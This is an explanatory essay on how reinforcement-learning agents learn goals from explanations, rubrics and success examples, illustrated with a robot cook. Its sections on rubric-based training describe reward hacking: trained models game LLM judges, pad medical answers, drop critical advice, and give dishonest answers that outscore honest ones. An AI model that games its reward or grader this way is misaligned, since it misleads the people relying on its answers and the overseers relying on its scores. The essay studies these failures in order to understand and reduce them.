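# Goals that resist explanation or description as an end state, and what this means for reward learning

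## What does it take to give a learning agent a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The score represents the goal, and somebody has to supply it. This is easy for chess, where a win earns one point, a loss minus one, and a draw zero. Most of what people want done is harder to score, so researchers also build agents that infer the goal from people. A person can explain to such an agent what she wants, or show it what the finished result looks like.

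Some goals can't be fully conveyed by explaining them or by showing the end state. A baker can know that dough is ready without being able to say how she knows. A photograph of a salad doesn't show which cutting board the cook used. Goals like these are ordinary, and people manage to pass them on to one another, so what stops people from passing them on to a machine?

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a robot cook is preparing dinner for guests. A *state* is the situation at one moment, as the robot represents it (chicken in the oven, two clean plates, a bowl of flour). An *action* is something the robot can do to change the state, such as turning down the heat. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, from the empty counter to the served meal. The *end state* is the state of the world when the task is over. The robot's *policy* is its rule for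 choosing an action in each situation. A *reward function* assigns numbers to the robot's actions or the states it reaches, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total.

These pieces depend on each other more than they seem to. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing a slalom. They will notice different features of the slope, consider different moves and find different outcomes rewarding. Similarly, if the kitchen robot's representation of a state leaves out which board has touched raw chicken, no goal about boards can guide what it does.

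Most of the field assumes the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of some well-designed reward. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) call this hypothesis central to current theory, but say recent theoretical work casts doubt on it. The reward is usually a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on earlier history.

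*Reward learning* means inferring the reward function from human signals instead of writing it by hand. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the most general account of how this works. They treat every human signal as a choice among options, some of them never spelled out. A person who shows the robot how to lay a table has chosen that trajectory over all the others she could have shown. A person who hits the off switch prefers a robot that stands still to whatever it was about to do. The robot translates each option into a trajectory and then assumes that the person chooses well, but not perfectly:

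$$P(c \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c))\big)$$

Here *c* is the option the person chose, *ψ(c)* is the trajectory it stands for, *r* is a candidate reward function, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a candidate gives one trajectory a reward of 2 and its only rival a reward of 1, and *β* is 1, the person should pick the better trajectory about 73 percent of the time. The robot observes the person's choice and shifts its belief toward the reward functions that made that choice likely.

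### Two channels and what each assumes

An *explanation* is any statement, in words, criteria or code, of what the person wants. It works only if the goal is *articulable*, meaning that someone can state it well enough for another judge to apply the statement. The robot must also translate a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" into trajectories, because rewards are assigned to trajectories. In one version of Jeon and colleagues' account, the robot treats the sentence as a random draw from all the trajectories that fit it, each equally likely.

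Current systems translate language into goals in several ways. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a review of language in robots and other embodied agents, describes one system, ViLaIn, that turns an instruction and a view of the scene into a formal planning problem with objects, a starting state and a goal. Another, Hi Robot, leaves the instruction open to change and updates its commands when the user interrupts. Few builders seem to expect language alone to be enough, though. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to identify which features of a task matter and demonstrations to determine how much each one matters. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses demonstrations to work out what the user meant by ambiguous commands.

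Showing the finished result avoids words, but it assumes that the goal is *recognisable*, meaning that a judge who looks at the end state can tell whether the agent achieved it. This holds for fewer goals than one might think. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by Poole and Mackworth, sorts a planning agent's goals into four kinds. An achievement goal must be true in the final state. A maintenance goal must hold in every state along the way (never leave the gas on unlit), a transient goal must come true at some point (taste the sauce), and a resource goal limits the use of some resource. Only the achievement goal is by definition a fact about the end state, and it is the kind the textbook's chapter concentrates on.

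In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person sees two paths, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around. Both paths end in the same place, so the robot learns from this choice to avoid the rug but learns nothing about where to finish. A picture of the robot at its destination would show where to finish but not that it should avoid the rug. Whether that omission matters depends on what the person cares about. In an example from Amir and colleagues, every route to a park is equally good until the walker also wants a coffee on the way. The routes then fall into two groups, those that include a coffee and those that don't, and knowing only that the walker arrived isn't enough to tell which kind they took.

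### Five goals for a robot cook

Suppose the hosts want five things from their robot cook. They want the dish on the table. They want the cook not to cut salad on a board soiled by raw chicken, which is a *process constraint*, a requirement on how a result is achieved. They want dough that feels right, which takes *tacit knowledge*, knowledge a person uses but cannot or does not state. They want a table that makes their guests feel welcome, which depends on taste and social norms. And they want the cook to develop its menu over the years, which is an *open-ended task* because no state completes it.

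| | Recognisable in the end state | Not recognisable in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| Articulable | The dish on the table | No salad from a board soiled by raw chicken |
| Not articulable | Dough that feels right; a table that makes guests feel welcome | A menu that develops over the years |

The salad's placement is the most certain. The rule fits in one sentence, and ordinary people can apply it. ODPHP's *Increase the proportion of people who use separate cutting boards*, a page from the US government's disease-prevention office, reports that 88 percent of consumers used their boards correctly after cutting raw meat, chicken or fish in 2016. But the finished salad looks the same whether or not the cook followed the rule. The United States Department of Agriculture tells consumers that bacteria that cause disease do not generally change the taste, smell or appearance of food. A laboratory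 test would often find them, so what counts as "recognisable" depends on the judge's instruments. However, if a cook breaks the rule and no bacteria happen to reach the salad, no test of the salad will reveal the broken rule.

The other placements are easier to dispute. Bakers can say a fair amount about dough, such as how fast it should spring back when pressed, so part of that goal belongs in the upper row. Recognising that the goal has been met also requires touching the dough, which a robot with only a camera can't do.

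The welcoming table fits its cell least well. Etiquette books describe some of what makes a table welcoming, and some of the welcome may lie in how the host behaves, which the end state doesn't contain. The goal for the menu can be stated as "make it better every year", but two judges who applied that sentence would soon disagree. The menu is also in the right-hand column for a different reason from the salad. Nothing about the menu is hidden, and anyone can judge this season's, but there is no final menu to inspect.

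In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) used a version of this table to ask when an organisation can steer its people by watching what they do and when by measuring what they produce. The Apollo moon programme could do both, because the engineers could specify every step and see whether the capsule came back. In a tin-can plant, the steps are so well understood that a manager can watch them being carried out without inspecting the cans. Nobody can write rules for being a good buyer at a women's fashion boutique, but sales and markdowns are easy to count. Neither approach works in a corporate research laboratory, so the firm picks people whose long schooling has already given them the right values.

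The match with the robot cook is close but not exact. Ouchi asks whether a manager knows which steps lead to the result, while the rows above concern whether anyone can state what the result should be. Still, his laboratory is a useful precedent because it shows that organisations can control work even when neither rules nor measurements are adequate. Ouchi says this kind of control needs broad agreement on values and beliefs, and that newcomers take years to learn what insiders never wrote down.

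### The form of a goal and what it stands for

The table sorts goals by whether they can be conveyed to a learning agent. Separating a goal from the way it is written helps explain why some can't be. Abel and Ho (2026) borrow this distinction from linguistics in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form (syntax) but describe the same event (semantics). They argue that goals also have a syntax and a semantics. The form can be a reward function, a logical formula or a program, and its meaning is a preference over behaviour, which is an ordering of policies from better to worse.

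A reward of 7 therefore means nothing on its own. If every reward in the kitchen is doubled, the robot still ranks all its policies in the same order, so its goal is unchanged. The choice of form can still matter a good deal in practice. Abel and Ho compare the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more. The two favour much the same behaviour, but cooking at home is easier to plan for, since one can begin with a single dish instead of a long list of restaurants to avoid.

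Carelessly changing the form of a goal can also change the goal itself. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself for each day on which she beats the previous day's time. If she loses no reward for slower days, her best policy is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. Similarly, a robot that earns a point for every plate it washes has a reason to dirty clean plates so that it can wash them again.

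With form and preference apart, three different reasons for resistance come into view.

The hosts may have a definite preference that the formal language cannot express. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that, in any finite environment, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward function can express. The cutting board is a simple example of a language falling short. If the state records only where things are now, a Markov reward cannot penalise putting salad on a board that held raw chicken an hour ago. It can if the state also records whether the board has touched raw chicken.

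The person may lack the words to describe the goal. A reward function that gives reward exactly when the dough is right is mathematically possible, and the baker's preferences among lumps of dough may be stable, but neither she nor anyone who interviews her can write the function.

A goal may also be unsettled. The hosts don't know what they will want to eat in five years, and the answer will depend partly on what the cook serves them until then. Theories of learning tend to skip this case. Molinaro and Collins attribute this to laboratory experiments, where participants mostly pursue an objective that the experimenter has set, whereas outside the laboratory people choose their goals based on what they expect to gain, past success and watching others. An unsettled goal is also hard to fit into Abel and Ho's scheme, which defines a goal's meaning by a preference ordering, because the hosts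 don't yet have a full ordering of menus. Abel and Ho do mention a related difficulty, the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some experiences can't be ranked against each other at all.

Knowing which reason applies is useful because a remedy for one does little for the others. For example, a more powerful formal language would not help the baker, and asking the hosts more questions tonight would not settle the menu for 2031.

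Claims that a goal resists description also differ in strength. The theorem about Markov reward proves that some goals cannot be expressed, but only in the language of Markov rewards. Abel and Ho list more expressive languages, including temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to the order of events, and programs that compute rewards. The claim that nobody has written down when dough is ready is much weaker, because it describes the present state of the art, and a good sensor could overturn it next year. The case of Ouchi's research laboratory falls somewhere between. The firm can measure whether a discovery succeeded, but the result may take ten, twenty or fifty years to arrive, which is too late to guide the scientist.

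### Targets and scores

The word "goal" is ambiguous in one more way. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes *target states*, the states an agent's actions aim at, from *success metrics*, the quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. Its author later clarified that "success" here means success from the agent's own point of view, not from that of the person trying to align it. Suppose the robot cook trains on a score that a camera gives to each finished table. The score is the metric, and the target is whatever sort of table the policy has learned to produce. If glazed wax chicken photographs better than roast chicken, the target may be a table with wax chicken. Neither the metric nor the target is guaranteed to match what the hosts want.

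A target can exist without a metric. A commenter under *On Goal-Models* (2026), another essay from the same circle, gives the decision transformer as an example. The designer trains a model to predict how recorded games unfold, conditions it on the player eventually winning, and has the agent take the actions the model predicts. The commenter points out that such an agent has no reward function. The menu has a metric but no target, because the hosts can rank this season's menu above the last one, but no menu will ever count as finished.

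Showing a robot an end state gives it a target. An explanation can give it either a target, such as "chicken on the table at eight", or a scale for comparing outcomes, such as "the less salt the better". When a robot is learning to knead dough by trial and error, a baker's nod can confirm that a finished lump is right. But if the first hundred lumps are all wrong, the robot also needs some sign of which ones came closer.

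## How does an agent learn a goal from an explanation, and where does that fail?

The sentence "put the chicken on the table" has no effect on a reinforcement learner until something converts it into reward. Researchers do this in four main ways: they train a network to recognise states that satisfy a command, infer what a speaker values from what she chose to say, have a language model write the reward function as code, or have one grade the agent's output against written criteria. In every case, part of the goal comes from something other than the explanation, such as a set of examples, a test of success or the way the grading model interprets the criteria.

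### Learning what a command means

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, built a grid world in which an agent moves coloured blocks in response to commands such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks". Programming a reward for that command is tedious, because the L can be anywhere on the grid, in any orientation, with irrelevant blue blocks also present. So they trained a second network, the reward model, to estimate the probability that a given state satisfies a given command. The agent receives a reward of 1 when that probability is above one half and 0 otherwise.

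The reward model learns from positive and negative examples. The positives are a fixed set of commands paired with end states that satisfy them. The negatives are commands paired with states the agent has recently reached while attempting them. Once the agent starts to succeed, its successes are also labeled as negatives, which trains the reward model to reject correct states. The fix was to rank the agent's states by the reward model's estimate and discard the highest as probable successes. Training worked best when only the lowest 25 percent were kept as negatives.

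The agent succeeded in 99.5 percent of attempts on 990 commands about spatial relations, compared with 99.9 percent for the best agent trained on a hand-programmed reward. It reached only about 60 percent with 8,000 examples, and the best results required more than 100,000.

The words in this system get their meaning from sample end states. "Put a red circle north of a blue square" leaves open whether the circle must touch the square. The researchers decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that the circle must sit in the cell immediately above, and the agent had to work this out from the examples. A command here is a label for a set of end states, so the method needs goals that are recognisable more than goals that are articulable. "Dough that feels right" would do as a command if somebody supplied enough good lumps and a sensor that could tell them apart. "Don't cut salad on the chicken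 board" would not, because the reward model only ever sees states. (Agents can also learn from success examples with no words attached, which is the next section's subject.)

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations to teach an agent what commands mean. They used 1,413 tasks in simulated houses, such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed", with 10 demonstrations per task. Their method adjusts a reward function until the optimal behaviour under it matches the states and actions in the demonstrations. They learned a reward instead of a policy because "go to the fruit bowl" requires a different route in every house, while a fruit-bowl detector can serve as the reward in all of them. The learned rewards carried over to unfamiliar houses, where policies trained directly on the commands did poorly, but training required a complete model of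 how each house works. Every command in the study named a destination, though demonstrations could in principle also teach the meaning of a command about *how* to do something.

### Saying what to do and saying what matters

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies how much an agent that already understands the words can learn about a person's goal from one remark. In the study, a guide advises mushroom pickers. Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its value is the sum of the values of those two features. The guide can give an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of one feature ("blue is worth −2").

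The guide sees only the first patch of mushrooms the picker will visit. If the picker will visit *H* patches in all, the usefulness of a remark is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

where the first term is the reward the picker can expect in the visible patch and the second is the average over patches nobody has seen yet. Take an instruction that earns 1 point in this patch and 0.2 on average elsewhere, since it is no help where that mushroom doesn't grow. Compare it with a description that earns 0.2 here and 0.8 elsewhere. With one patch to visit, the instruction wins by 1 to 0.2. With four, the description wins by 0.65 to 0.4. Simulations by Sumers and colleagues followed this pattern, and at long enough horizons their ideal guide gave only descriptions.

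A picker who listens literally takes the guide's remark at face value, while a pragmatic listener also considers which feature values would have led a helpful guide to choose that remark over the alternatives, much as Jeon and colleagues treat any human signal as a choice among options. The answer depends on how far ahead the guide was thinking. "Pick the spotted red one", said about a single patch, reveals little about mushrooms in general. The researchers' most robust listener therefore infers the guide's horizon and the feature values together, and takes an instruction as a hint that the guide was thinking only of today.

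They tested this on 99 people, who gave 2,772 pieces of advice to imaginary tourists with one, two or four patches on their itineraries. Participants favoured instructions when there was one patch and descriptions when there were more. After a typical remark, a literal listener could earn an average of 0.79 in future patches, and the listener that inferred the horizon could earn 0.94. Advice also sped up learning by trial and error. Compared with always choosing the best mushroom, a learner with no advice lost 12.14 points over 25 picks, a literal listener lost 10.23 and the listener that inferred the horizon lost 9.55.

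These gains are modest compared with the average of 1.75 per patch for a picker who knew all the values, since one remark leaves a good deal unsaid. The experiment also started from a goal that could be put fully into words. The researchers chose the features, taught participants what each was worth and had them pick remarks from drop-down menus. A baker who can't name the features of good dough can't describe it to a robot, although she can still say "stop kneading now". Her instruction helps with this lump but teaches the robot little about the next one. Sumers and colleagues suggest that instructions may also be the better choice when a preference depends on what happened earlier, as the rule about cutting boards does.

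### Reward functions written by a language model

A language model can skip the inference and write the reward function itself. The best-known system that does this is Eureka (2023). *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes how it works. A language model reads the source code of the simulated environment and writes a batch of candidate reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one and returns a summary of the training to the language model, which writes an improved batch. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts' reward design in 83 percent of 29 environments, including one in which a robot hand spins a pen.

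Eureka needs a separate measure of success to choose the best candidate. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can't define good performance for itself. In the usual tests, the benchmark supplies the measure. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), a later system tested on many of the same tasks, also relies on the benchmark's fitness functions. The language model adds a more detailed reward that is easier to learn from. In the kneading example, it writes the signal that shows which bad lumps came closer, but somebody must already have programmed a test to stand in for the baker's nod.

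Most of Eureka's successors improve the search but keep this dependence. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a tree of reward programs. It grades the results on a scale where 0 matches the benchmark's simple reward and 1 matches the reward written by the task's human designers. A method that scores 70 when the simple reward scores 20 and the designers' reward scores 60 therefore gets 1.25. *RDA* (2026) changes the feedback. Eureka revises its code using the minimum, mean and maximum of each part of the reward, whereas RDA uses images of the agent's behaviour to work out what went wrong. In RDA's comparison, both systems use GPT-5 and the same training budget, but the environment code given to the Eureka baseline still contains the success condition.

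*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes an exception, a system that designs rewards for a racing agent without using a fitness function during the search. Instead, it relies on judgments of how trained agents drive. One model describes pairs of video clips of the agents, another picks the better driver in each pair, and the system uses a ranking to select the winning reward, which a person then comments on.

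*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure that non-experts could follow, and it relies on measurement just as generated code does. The user keeps asking why each objective matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The user then finds measurable stand-ins for the remaining objectives and compares pairs of outcomes to set the weights. The procedure assumes that every objective has measurable stand-ins, and where one doesn't, Shi and Knox suggest breaking it into more concrete parts or redefining it. Their stand-in for a passenger's discomfort is a passenger satisfaction score, which amounts to asking the passenger. The hosts could likewise ask their guests to rate how welcoming the table is out of ten, but then most of the information about the goal would come from the guests' reactions and very little from the explanation.

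### Rubrics

Language models do a lot of work for which nobody can program a test of success, such as giving medical advice. The usual answer is a rubric, a list of written, weighted criteria. A second language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The standard reward, in the form given by *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

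Here *w* is a criterion's weight, which is negative for things the answer should avoid, and *s* is the judge's verdict, 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator includes only the positive weights, and clipping turns any result below 0 into 0. In training, the model writes several answers to each question, and an update makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

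Suppose a parent writes that her two-month-old has a fever. An invented rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency care now | 4 | Yes | No |
| Lists danger signs | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Advises frequent feeds | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a medicine unsafe for infants | −3 | No | No |
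| **Score** | | **0.6** | **0.6** |

The positive weights add up to 10, and answer A gets 6 points, for a score of 0.6. Removing the advice to seek emergency care lowers the score to 0.2. Adding two easy tips brings it back to 0.6 and produces answer B, which could lead to the baby's death. An answer that only recommended the unsafe medicine would score −0.3, which clipping raises to 0.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. People care about many things at once, but a reward reduces them to one number, so very different behaviours get the same score. Training then favours whichever of those behaviours is easiest to produce. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises while the thing people wanted gets worse.

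With rubrics, this can happen because the judge misapplies a criterion, because the rubric omits or misstates something important, or because adding up the scores lets easy criteria make up for a critical one. These causes are worth distinguishing because the judge in the example made no mistake, so a better judge would not help with answer B.

### When the judge misapplies the text

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) varied only the judge, keeping the questions and rubrics fixed, to isolate the judge's mistakes. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one set of runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. In a check before training, the weak judge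 agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria for which an answer had newly gained credit were rejected by all three panel members. Under the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent with no upward trend. A better judge therefore helps a lot, but a noticeable part of what the model learns is still how to get undeserved credit.

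In about a third of the 53,447 mistakes, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted an answer that had only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. This suggests that these are general weaknesses of checking text against criteria rather than of one model.

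*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple fix, which is to remove a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step before computing the reward. All answers to the same question are scored on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one stock criterion ("well organised", say) then earns reward only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

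They trained models of three sizes using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score went on climbing to 72 percent. These are the results for that model when half the criteria were dropped:

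| | Best score, no dropout | Best score, dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline in scores. The best scores with and without it barely differ, so a team that could run the stronger judge often enough to stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout. In the medical tests, dropping 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. The comparisons use only one run per condition.

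Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a copy may survive when the original is dropped. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further raised the scores the stronger judge gave in both subjects and at every model size. But that judge also used rubrics, so these results provide little evidence about qualities that no rubric mentions.

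### When the text leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such omissions by asking the same panel of frontier models to choose between answers from before and after training with the strong judge. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of medical questions. When it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent.

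In ratings made without a rubric, on a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics did little to penalize those losses, since about 90 percent of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9 percent to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer includes, but not all the ways an answer can be bloated, misleading or slightly wrong.

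This is strong evidence that the rubric and the judges' overall sense of quality diverged, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers acknowledge that the link to missing penalties is only a correlation, and each setup had only one training run. The judges without a rubric were language models, whose judgments may not match a patient's or a doctor's.

A rubric can also reward the wrong answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence, so the only honest reply is to say so. They had language models write rubrics for these questions and asked another model to write the answer that would score highest. One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, based on documents that reported no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion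 for "0.0%", as though the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100, and an honest reply scored 36.

Across eleven rubric-writing models and 150 such questions, a dishonest answer matched or beat the honest one in 8 to 26 percent of cases. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are uncertain. On a harder set of 45 questions, one rubric writer's rate ranged from 33 to 76 percent depending only on how the model that checked for dishonesty was set up. They also didn't train a model on the rubrics, so the study measures the opportunity for reward hacking rather than the hacking itself. Still, rubrics written to match the researchers' own statement of what an honest answer must contain failed on none of the 45, which shows that these goals could be put into words and that the rubric writers had done so badly.

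### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the sum. Its experiments trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics, then measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person. A language model applied both sets of criteria, so no clinician judged the answers directly.

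Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and the model's answers became four times as long as before. It answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

The incentive was visible before any training. In 300 clinical cases, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they only paraphrased an answer.

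The proposed repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. In the fever example, one group might cover emergency care, danger signs and avoiding the unsafe medicine, with a weight of 9, and the other might cover the temperature and feeding tips, with a weight of 4. Answer A now scores 9/13, or 0.69, and answer B scores 4/13, or 0.31. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

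The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

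Shortening the answers and changing the weights hardly helped. Grouping the criteria helped even though their wording stayed the same, so adding up their scores is part of the problem. But grouping recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and the full method recovered 10.8. A model trained with ProRubric still does much worse on the physicians' criteria than one with no training.

The rest may arise partly because scores still add up across groups, so an answer can fail one group and earn credit in another. Omissions from the rubric probably matter as well. Adding correct material that the criteria didn't cover raised the ordinary rubric reward by 22.7 points in medicine, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. A careful judge with precise criteria should give no credit for such material, so lenient judging or loose wording presumably contributes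 too. This explanation is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues', and neither study shows that its own cause is the main one.

In the row with one overall score, the judge read the complete list of criteria and gave a single mark. This worked as well as ProRubric in medicine, although no text stated how the judge traded one criterion against another. That is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to put the whole goal into the text. The single mark did less well in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with ProRubric's 7.5.

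Training on a rubric does not always do harm. In writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the ordinary weighted sum, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't know why. Writing may suit this kind of reward. A later section takes up the larger question of how much of people's taste a set of criteria can capture.

One comparison in the medical experiments used no reward. The researchers trained the same model to imitate sample answers released with the same rubrics, and its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, from 54.1 before training. On the physicians' criteria, showing the model good answers worked far better than scoring it against a written description of what good answers contain. Imitation also had drawbacks, including a 12-point drop on a hard science test for a larger version of the model.

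## How does an agent learn a goal from examples of success or by working backward from reward?

A photograph of a well-laid table is a *success example*, a sample end state in which somebody has accomplished the task. It contains less information than the sample answers that helped the medical model, because it doesn't show how the task was done. But it is easy to supply. Someone who has no idea how a one-armed robot should lay a table can lay it herself with two hands and photograph it, or find a picture on the internet.

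An agent can use an end state like this in two ways. It can learn to predict whether its current actions will lead to a state like the examples, and then choose actions that make this more likely. Or it can search backward from the end state for states that could have led to it.

### Predicting success

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) calls learning from examples of success *example-based control*. The agent receives a set of success examples and can act in its environment, but it has no reward function. It tries to maximise the probability of being in a successful state at a randomly drawn future step. The step Δ moves ahead has probability (1 − γ)γ^Δ of being drawn, where γ is just below 1, so early success counts for more than late success.

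Earlier methods did this in two stages. They trained a classifier to recognise success, much as Bahdanau and colleagues did for commands, and then used its output as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Eysenbach and colleagues train a single classifier that looks at a state and an action and predicts *future* success directly. They weight its training data so that, if *C* is the output, the ratio *C*/(1 − *C*) equals the probability of future success. An output of one half therefore means certain success. A correct classifier satisfies this equation:

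$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the probability that the current state already counts as success, multiplied by 1 − γ. The second is the chance of success from the next state, averaged over the possible next states and the policy's possible actions. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a table, once laid, stays laid. The laid table has a ratio of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. A state that is certain to lead to the laid table in one step has a ratio of 0.9, and a state certain to lead there in two steps has a ratio of 0.81.

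The agent can't compute the first term because nobody has told it which states count as success, so the training procedure uses the examples instead. In each round, the procedure trains the classifier on some success examples, with a target output of 1 and a small weight of 1 − γ, and on transitions from the agent's own experience. For each transition, it computes the ratio at the next state, *w*, and moves the output for the current state toward γ*w*/(1 + γ*w*). If γ is 0.9 and *w* is 0.5, the target is 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31, which is the output whose ratio is 0.45. Predictions of success thus spread from the examples to the states that lead to them, while the policy shifts toward the actions the classifier rates highest.

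Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the procedure converges in problems small enough for a table of values. They also prove that its expected updates match those of a standard reinforcement learning method whose reward is (1 − γ) times the probability that the current state is a success. The examples therefore stand in for a reward function that depends only on the current state.

The researchers tested the method on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. It learned to hammer a nail and to pick an object out of a bin, two tasks on which none of the earlier methods they tried made any progress. In another test, a robot arm learned to reach an object even though the object's size changed with every attempt, so the arm could never reproduce an example exactly. No method learned the harder tasks from camera images, and the classifier's outputs were too poorly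 calibrated to be trusted as probabilities. The method also failed when the researchers gave it complete expert trajectories instead of end states, presumably because it then treats the starting state, such as a bare counter, as a success too.

If the simulated tasks are any guide, a baker teaching the feel of good dough this way would need to provide a couple of hundred good samples.

### What the examples leave open

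A pile of success examples does not reveal how often each kind of state satisfies the person who collected them. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(e=1\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(e=1)$$

where *U* stands for the user. The numerator is how common the state is among the examples. The denominator is how often the user visited that state at all, successfully or not, and the agent has no record of this.

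Suppose a host puts away 200 dishes and photographs the 100 that end up where she is happy with them. Eighty photographs show a high shelf and 20 show a low one. These same photographs are consistent with different success rates for the two shelves. If she tried the high shelf 160 times and the low one 40 times, each satisfied her half the time. If she tried the high shelf 180 times and the low one 20 times, the high shelf satisfied her 44 percent of the time and the low shelf every time.

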